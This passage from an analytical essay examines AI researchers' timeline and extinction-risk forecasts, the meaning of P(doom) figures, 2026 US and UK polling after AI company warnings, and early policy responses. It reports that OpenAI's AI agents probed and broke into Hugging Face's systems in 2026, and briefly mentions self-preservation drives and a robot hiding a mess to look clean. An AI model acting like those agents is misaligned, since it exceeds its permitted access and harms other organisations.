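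A forecaster who makes good use of the evidence should move a date later about as often as earlier. If she expects to move it earlier next year, she should move it now. The researchers' date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. These moves fit the results of the contests, in which forecasters also underestimated progress, but two moves in the same direction do not prove a bias. The 2016 respondents were about right that machines would translate well by 2024. However, they expected machines to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT was already doing so in 2022.

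### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts also asks researchers when it will be possible to automate every occupation. A machine that can do every task could do all the tasks in any occupation, so the dates for every task and every occupation should be close together. In 2023 the researchers gave 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. In the latest survey they gave 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years, and the people who ran the survey do not know why it is so large. Smaller changes to the question also affect the answers. People give earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% than when asked for the chance within a fixed number of years.

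Quoting 2042 as the year when researchers expect AI to match people leaves out another answer from the same survey, which puts something very similar at the end of the century. Both dates became earlier from one survey to the next, and that change is more informative than any single year.

The answers about extinction depend less on the wording. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in three versions, one of which is limited to the next hundred years. In 2023 the median for each version was either 5% or 10%. In the latest survey the median for the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

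A median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. He thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence. People can also copy one another, and someone who has no idea may well say 10% if that is the figure everyone has heard.

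The researchers were also divided over which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. More of them were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). Portfolio also describes a different survey of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can, without contradiction, believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and worry more about something that is already happening.

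### Who did not answer

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take the latest survey, and about 10% replied. About 760 respondents, or 4% of those invited, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. If most of the rest of those invited thought the danger absurd, the true median could be close to zero.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt this, mostly from the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The best check looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than people, and so had no strong reason to join a survey to promote the subject. Their median answer was also 5%.

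This makes a large bias unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Among researchers who think little about the subject, those who reply may still differ from those who don't. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less of their research.

The check also points to another weakness. If people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, their answer may not reflect any knowledge. A participant in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, doubted that so many respondents could all be experts. Someone replied that the respondents were experts in machine learning and that nobody had claimed they were experts in risk.

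### Other forecasts, other events

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls this the best forecasting attempt its writers know of, because the institute asks for specific predictions and later checks them. In April and May 2026, the panel answered questions about when AGI would arrive, and the institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The report defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

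That condition is easy to miss. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it arrives this century, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median date is later than 2050.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the other end of the range. The scenario's first major milestone is an AI that can do the work of a leading company's best programmers, only faster and more cheaply. It places this in March 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and gave his estimate as "around 2030".

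| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task, including physical ones | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026, experts | AI beats top professionals in all non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI outperforms the best programmers | March 2027 in the scenario |

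Much of the difference between *AI 2027* and the other forecasts comes from their definitions, since AI could outperform programmers long before it outperforms nurses. Definitions do not explain the difference between the two large groups, because the institute's panel was asked about a milestone that is easier to reach, with no physical work, yet gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, who had answered more than a year earlier. Either the two groups disagree, or one of them did not take the definition literally.

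A forecast like the AI Futures Project's depends heavily on rates of growth. In its April 2026 update, the project estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that length is *H* hours now and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target of *T* hours in *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. That is 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and about four years if each takes seven, roughly the average between 2019 and 2025. The formula assumes that the trend continues, as Henry Adams assumed about coal, and that a long task is only a larger version of a short one.

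In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that AGI already existed, under a definition that required only that it match a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Another 24% expected it within two years, although 52% of the whole sample thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The survey is too small to represent the field, but it shows that a predicted date for AGI means little without a definition of the term.

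### Does knowing the arguments make experts more worried?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Two-thirds of those who answered were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Respondents needed only a year's experience in machine learning or one published paper, so the "experts" include some doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported the study.

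Field asked people how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements. The answers tended to form two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, thought people could always switch it off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned. Even so, 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks.

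Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. In the results, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

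His data are too weak to establish that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and a good part of them were probably the handful of safety researchers, whose job is to worry about the risks. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, so the correlation doesn't show that reading more would make other people worry.

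Field's experiment bears more directly on cause and effect. He randomly assigned each participant a short reading and asked for their views before and after. One group read from Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, another from Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, and a third from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner vividly described the near future. The control group read a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction.

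Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly do better than the control article. Field took this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 in each group. Because their answers varied so much, comparing two groups' final ratings would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive but could still miss a modest effect. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction had shifted the public's answers by less than 0.3 points, also on a five-point scale. Few people would have expected one short text to win over many experts, and Field's experiment shows that it did not.

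### What a P(doom) figure means

Some of Field's respondents would summarise their views in a single number called P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number expresses a degree of belief, like the odds at which someone would bet, and is not based on a count of past cases. The term began as slang among people who discussed AI risk online, and newspapers began using it in 2023.

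Two people can give different numbers because they are answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete? (2026)* compares three figures from the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger's was for extinction within a decade, Geoffrey Irving's had no time limit, and Marcus Williams's was for three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Comparing these figures therefore doesn't show which of the three men is calmest or most alarmed.

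An estimate of risk can depend heavily on the period it covers. A 10% chance in each decade amounts to about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³). If the danger stayed constant, Hinton's figure of 10% within ten years would therefore imply a higher risk than his older estimate of 10 to 20% within thirty.

People can also give the same number for different reasons. Suppose one person sees a 20% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Another is certain that someone will build one and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Both have a P(doom) of 10%, but the first should care most about preventing anyone from building a superintelligence, and the second about improving the already good odds of avoiding catastrophe once it is built.

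"Catastrophe" can mean much less than extinction. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts thought that, on current trends, 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The study itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, gives the period as five years. The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, which Hurricane Katrina met by costing more than $100 billion. The researchers also warned against combining the risks into one figure. Treating 18 risks of 10% as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the categories overlap.

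A P(doom) estimate cannot be checked in the usual way either. If one person says 1% for the next ten years and another says 10%, and everyone survives, an observer who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the first by only 52 to 48. If everyone dies, no one will be left to check the forecasts. The estimate is still useful for testing whether someone's views are consistent. For example, a person who says 30% and opposes any spending on safety would need to explain why.

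### Whether to use the numbers at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against using probabilities of AI extinction to guide policy in their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a trustworthy probability must be based on comparable past cases or an accepted theory. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from data on millions of earlier drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from the physics of orbits and the craters of past impacts. In their view, extinction by AI has neither basis, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

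A record of being right can justify trusting a person's judgement, but forecasters earn their records on questions that come up often, such as elections. Those records are little evidence that they can predict rare events with no precedent. In the 2022 contest, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion. Neither the specialists' greater knowledge of AI nor the superforecasters' greater knowledge of forecasting clearly qualifies them to answer this question.

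Fisher and Severini reach a similar conclusion from history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think that advanced AI will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Knowing how to train a neural network does not answer any of these questions. Vinge, for instance, was more certain that superintelligence would come than about how anyone would build it. Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

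Fisher and Severini conclude that the public should hear from more than computer scientists, and that people who call a transformation inevitable bear the greatest burden of proof. They also point out that this belief can help make itself true, because a company that thinks someone will certainly build AGI has a reason to build it first. Their argument is strong against forecasts for the middle of the century but weaker against forecasts for the next year or two, because METR's measurements inside Anthropic are evidence about the technology and do not depend on a theory of history.

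Grace answers such objections in AI Impacts' FAQ by arguing that nobody can avoid guessing. Whether a government lets companies build AI quickly or restrains them, it is betting on how large and how near the danger is. She prefers the stated guesses of many informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She does not think the forecasts are very reliable, and would rather people treat them as a reason for closer study than act on the exact figures. The forecasts also disproved the reassuring claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

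Narayanan and Kapoor would not deny that governments have to decide. They prefer measures that make sense whatever the danger, but how far governments can find such measures depends on how burdensome each one is. Suppose that an inspection scheme is justified if the chance of catastrophe is at least 1%, and a long halt only if the chance is at least 25%. In the latest AI Impacts survey, more than half of the researchers gave figures well above 1%, and about a quarter gave figures of at least 25%. The case for inspections would hold even if the estimates were far off, but the case for or against a halt could change with the wording of a survey question.

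## What warnings do to public opinion

Most people hear about AI from the news, and people who issue public warnings hope the coverage will change what the public thinks or wants. Communication researchers have studied such effects since the 1960s, mainly in election campaigns, and they distinguish between agenda-setting and framing.

Agenda-setting is the process by which the press, the public or governments come to treat some issues as important. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues of the presidential campaign, and compared their answers with how much coverage each issue got. The two rankings were almost identical. Editors might have covered what their readers already cared about, so in the 1980s Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder secretly re-edited a week of television news and showed it to volunteers.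 Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem usually came to rate it as more important.

Framing is the choice of which facts, causes and remedies to stress when presenting an issue. A journalist can describe the July attack on Hugging Face as a security failure at OpenAI, which suggests fines and tighter access, or as an early case of machines escaping control, which suggests a halt. Both stories put AI on the agenda, but they may lead readers to support different remedies.

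Polls on AI mostly measure concern, which people express when asked about a subject, rather than salience, which is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. Concern is easy to express. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. A quarter thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44% for AI and 70% for nuclear weapons. Alien invasion is not an election issue, so a high level of concern about AI does not by itself mean that anyone will vote on the issue.

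### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a London polling firm, began interviewing Americans for Politico on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results. Other pollsters followed within days. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report those organisations' own polls. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

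| Pollster | Date in 2026 | American adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| YouGov, for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Ipsos, for Reuters | 17–20 September | 1,277 | AI's present effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
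| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | National sample | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | National sample | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Newspapers reported the Politico poll as showing that 63% of Americans believe AI could destroy humanity. That total includes everyone who called the risk "moderate", and only 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian news report on the same poll, reports that another 15% thought the risk very small, 7% saw none, and 15% could not answer.

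Among people who gave an answer, the figure is about 74% in both polls. Quinnipiac's overall figure of 73% is much higher because only about 2% of its respondents gave no answer. The match may be a coincidence, since the two pollsters asked about different things, and a person can be concerned about a danger she considers unlikely.

In a one-question survey on 10 September, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic" or an "unrealistic" prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably choose either.

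Support for stopping AI varies even more with the wording of the question. Public First asked people to choose between pausing development, on the grounds that AI was already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of its benefits. They preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would apparently accept a slowdown.

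Still, the polls consistently show that few people want AI to move faster. In the AP-NORC poll, people who thought development was too fast outnumbered those who thought it was too slow by eight to one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad. These differences are too large to be explained by the wording of the questions.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

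The September pollsters all asked different questions, so their results cannot be compared with each other or with older polls to show a trend. The only reliable comparisons come from pollsters who repeated a question word for word.

The longest such series on extinction began in 2023. On 3 April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). It asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November. A survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, used almost the same words. The table compares these results with two series on AI's effects in general. Quinnipiac's earlier figures come from Birnbaum (2026), *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*.

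| View | Date | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | 46% |
| | November 2023 | 43% |
| | November–December 2024 | 36% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | April 2025 | 44% |
| | March 2026 | 55% |
| | September 2026 | 53% |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | August 2026 | 36% |
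| | September 2026 | 39% |

The early YouGov figures show no lasting rise in concern on this question after the most famous warnings of 2023, which counts against the idea that warnings steadily raise public fear. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction both came between the two surveys that year, and concern fell by three points, slightly more than chance alone would usually produce. It had fallen further by the end of 2024. The first survey, in April, is an imperfect baseline because YouGov took it about two weeks after the pause letter, when concern may already have been unusually high. Concern might also have fallen faster without the later warnings, as people got used to ChatGPT.

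Concern later rose again, but mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Those changes average to a rise of nine points, though the national change could be larger or smaller depending on moderates. Comparing YouGov's 43% from November 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% gives a rise of thirty points, but most of that is probably because the two polls asked different questions.

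Other recent polls also show a political divide, and its size again depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Clearer Thinking had studied how much Americans worried about 16 possible problems with AI and found that political alignment had no significant effect on their overall concern.

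Voters may be taking cues from their party's leaders. Trump had made fast AI development his own policy and dismissed talk of extinction, so a warning about AI had also become a criticism of the president. That could make Democrats more receptive and Republicans less so, whatever either group thought of the arguments. YouGov's figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, since liberals may also have changed their minds about technology companies for other reasons.

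### Warnings and incidents in the same weeks

The September warnings reached people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is good evidence of coverage, the first requirement for agenda-setting, but the evidence that the warnings changed opinions is much weaker.

Most of the recent growth in pessimism came too early to be a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents or the company heads' calls for a slower pace. Between April 2025 and March 2026, before either event, Quinnipiac recorded an 11-point rise in the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good. Earlier warnings, such as the superintelligence statement of October 2025, may have contributed, but so may worries about work. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the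 share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period.

After the September warnings, Quinnipiac's figure was two points lower than in March. Reuters and Ipsos recorded their highest figure since they began asking in March, but it was only three points above August's. Each of their polls has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)). The three-point rise is within that margin, so it may reflect a real increase or only sampling error.

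These general questions may also miss changes in specific fears. Someone who already thought in March that AI would do more harm than good, perhaps because she feared for her job, could have begun to fear extinction in September and still given Quinnipiac the same answer.

Even a clear rise would not have shown the effect of the warnings alone, because many people learned of the break-in at Hugging Face in the same weeks as they heard Amodei's appeal. The Express Tribune published the Politico results on the same day it reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face two months before the main attack. Quinnipiac's release introduces its findings with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that covers both the warnings and the agents' actions.

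The two influences also strengthened each other. The attack made the employees' July letter more believable, and in the letter the employees urged readers to see the attack as part of something larger. In agenda-setting terms, the warnings supplied much of the frame for news of the attack. Pollsters could have separated the effects by describing only the break-in to one random group, only the warnings to another, and neither to a third. September's national polls did not do this, so they don't show how much of the public's fear came from each.

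### Tests of persuasion

Experiments can better show whether warnings change opinion. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments only slightly affected people's belief that AI could cause extinction. A longer argument, made in person, might have a larger effect.

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

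*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event. Attendees answered AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used each range's midpoint in their calculations. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after surveys of 89 of them.

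Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same estimate both times, 29 raised theirs, and 6 lowered theirs. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because the answers were grouped into ranges twenty points wide and the middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up.

| How much people had heard of the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
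|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most and gained the most confidence in their estimates. The result for self-described experts comes from two people out of ten, too few to show that the event reassured experts. The pattern still fits Severin Field's experiment, in which short warnings hardly changed researchers' views.

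The study cannot establish how much the event persuaded anyone, because it had no control group that answered twice without hearing the talk, or that heard a talk about something else. Although the surveys were anonymous, people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel that they ought to agree with him. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the end of humanity, and 93% of them already agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction before it began. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and strong agreement had risen from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares did not check whether the changes lasted, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. The study does suggest that an hour of argument can move some interested newcomers, at least immediately afterwards.

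### Whether people believe AI executives

To learn how much the messenger matters, researchers have to give everyone the same message and vary only its stated source. The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss did this in an experiment published in 1951. Students read identical articles on subjects such as nuclear submarines, credited either to a source they respected, like the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to one they distrusted, like the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The respected sources changed far more minds at first. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

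Neither Field nor Hoes and Gilardi ran this kind of test on warnings about AI. Field's texts came from different writers but also made different arguments. A useful study would compare how people respond to the same warning from Hinton, Amodei and a government inspector.

Polls suggest that AI executives start at a disadvantage. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot. In May, before most of the year's warnings, CBS News (2026) found that large majorities thought companies encouraged the use of AI in order to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies' aims included advancing science or making daily tasks easier.

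Yet about half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can believe that an AI leader is sincerely afraid and still not trust him to slow down. In a 1966 experiment, a convicted criminal persuaded people when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. Listeners give more credit to people who seem to argue against their own interests. An executive who asks for limits on his own product may benefit from the same effect, unless listeners conclude that the warning is an advertisement.

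In September 2026 the magazine *Noema* published an essay titled "Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety". The claim is plausible, because when a critic says that AI might kill people, the public can wait for the company to deny it, and loses that comfort if the company agrees. If the claim is right, executives who hope that candour will calm the public are mistaken.

The repeated polls only weakly support the claim that warnings make the public more anxious. After the company heads' appeals in September, anxiety rose slightly in one series and did not rise in the other. The polls also lack the most important comparison, which is how anxious people would have been if the executives had denied any danger while their companies' own AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers. A denial might have frightened people more. Higher anxiety counts against a warning only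 if the danger is small, and people who think it is large would be disappointed if the public stayed calm.

### What worried people do

In an Opinium poll from September 2026, almost one in four British adults said they were using AI less, or had stopped, because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. Among people aged 18 to 34, the figure was about a third.

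People are often poor judges of why they changed a habit, and a question that mentions the warnings can prompt them to give those as the reason. Before September, researchers at King's College London had found that 48% of the British public would rather avoid AI and 41% were afraid of it, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. A month after the warnings, half of Britons still used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

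Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. The Decoder reports that the share who use it for research rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, the same period in which Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise in pessimism. In the YouGov survey on nine causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may make people take its power more seriously, or people who follow technology may both use AI more and hear more warnings.

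How people vote is a stricter test of how much an issue matters to them than the opinions they express. On 29 September, five weeks before the congressional elections of 3 November, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. Politico saw its own figures as signs of an "emerging tech-skeptical realignment of American politics", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

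The other answers in Quinnipiac's poll give less reason to expect AI to decide many votes. Voters thought Democrats would handle AI better than Republicans by 42% to 29%, about the same margin by which they preferred a Democratic House (51% to 39%). On health care, Democrats led by 24 points. On AI, 16% of voters gave no opinion on which party was better, compared with 4% to 6% on the other six issues in the poll. The AP-NORC poll similarly found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI.

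Voting intentions didn't change much either when the warnings came. Quinnipiac put the Democratic lead at 11 points on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, and at 12 points on 29 September. Other events could have hidden a small effect.

Data centres probably mattered more to local campaigns. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 65% of Americans opposed one in their own community, and nearly half opposed it strongly. Republicans were opposed by 52% to 18%. People mostly gave reasons such as the environment, local disruption and electricity bills, though some mentioned distrust of AI itself. Quinnipiac had also found 65% opposed in March, months before the company heads spoke out. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct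 channels of opposition". A candidate who wins votes by opposing a data centre may therefore not have gained from fear of superintelligence.

Analysts would need to find voters who ranked such fear above the cost of living, or candidates who stressed it and outperformed others in their party in similar districts, to show that it moved votes in November. Opinion can also change too quickly for polls to anticipate. In a discussion on The Argument, an American magazine, one participant recalled that polls had not shown how badly the end of the constitutional right to abortion would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. Another, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, feared that only a crisis would make AI matter as much to voters. The attack on Hugging Face was a crisis for the companies involved, but most households had no reason to notice it in their own lives.

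## What warnings do to governments and companies

Governments often ignore dangers that worry most voters, and sometimes act on ones that few voters think about. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain this in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. In the late 1970s he carried out 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington, and asked which subjects were taking up their time. He concluded that a government is likely to act when three things coincide:

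- people in government recognise a problem, often because of an accident, a crisis or a set of bad figures;
- specialists have a proposal ready that is workable, affordable and acceptable to their colleagues;
- the political moment is favourable, for instance because of an election or a change in the national mood.

The political scientist John Kingdon identified three conditions for policy change: a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics. He thought these developed largely independently, and he called the short period when they meet a "policy window". He also distinguished subjects that officials are paying attention to from those they are about to decide on. A crisis or an election can be enough to get a hearing in Congress, but a law usually needs all three conditions. A public warning about AI can help officials recognise a problem. It supplies a proposal only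 if its signatories have worked one out, and they have little control over elections.

Kingdon's account is a useful checklist but a weak test of cause and effect, because anyone looking back at a new law can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable moment. To judge what a warning achieved, it helps to know whether the policy was under way before the warning, whether officials cited it, and what else happened at the time.

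### Grants after the 2015 letter

The signatories of the January 2015 letter asked for research, and funding soon followed. Three days after the letter appeared, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, chosen from almost 300 applications. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. Recipients included Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Katja Grace.

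A year later, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper turned old worries about control into questions engineers could test, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to clean faster, or from covering a mess so that it can no longer see it.

Governments did much less. The Obama administration held workshops on AI in 2016 and published a report that October, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its officials concluded that the fear of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". In 2018 California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution endorsing 23 principles for AI from the institute's next conference.

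In Kingdon's terms, officials had looked at the problem and decided it was not yet theirs to address. The signatories had also not proposed a law for them to consider. Research grants did not need a policy window, because one rich donor could pay for them.

Some of this research would have happened without the letter. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out six months earlier, and Musk was already alarmed. But he had attended the conference where the letter circulated, and he gave the money to the people who drafted it, for the purpose they described. The letter and the conference probably made the grants happen sooner and spread them among more university researchers than Musk would have found alone. This is the clearest effect of any warning discussed here, though the grants were small compared with the more than $500 million Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind the year before.

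### The summit at Bletchley Park

The pause letter of March 2023 did not lead to the pause that was its main request. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", but he presented this as an existing plan. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release, but no law required them to keep the promise.

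The warnings had more influence on what officials talked about, as documents from 2023 show. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published a reply to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked the American president and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a summit. In September, von der Leyen quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, a week before he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

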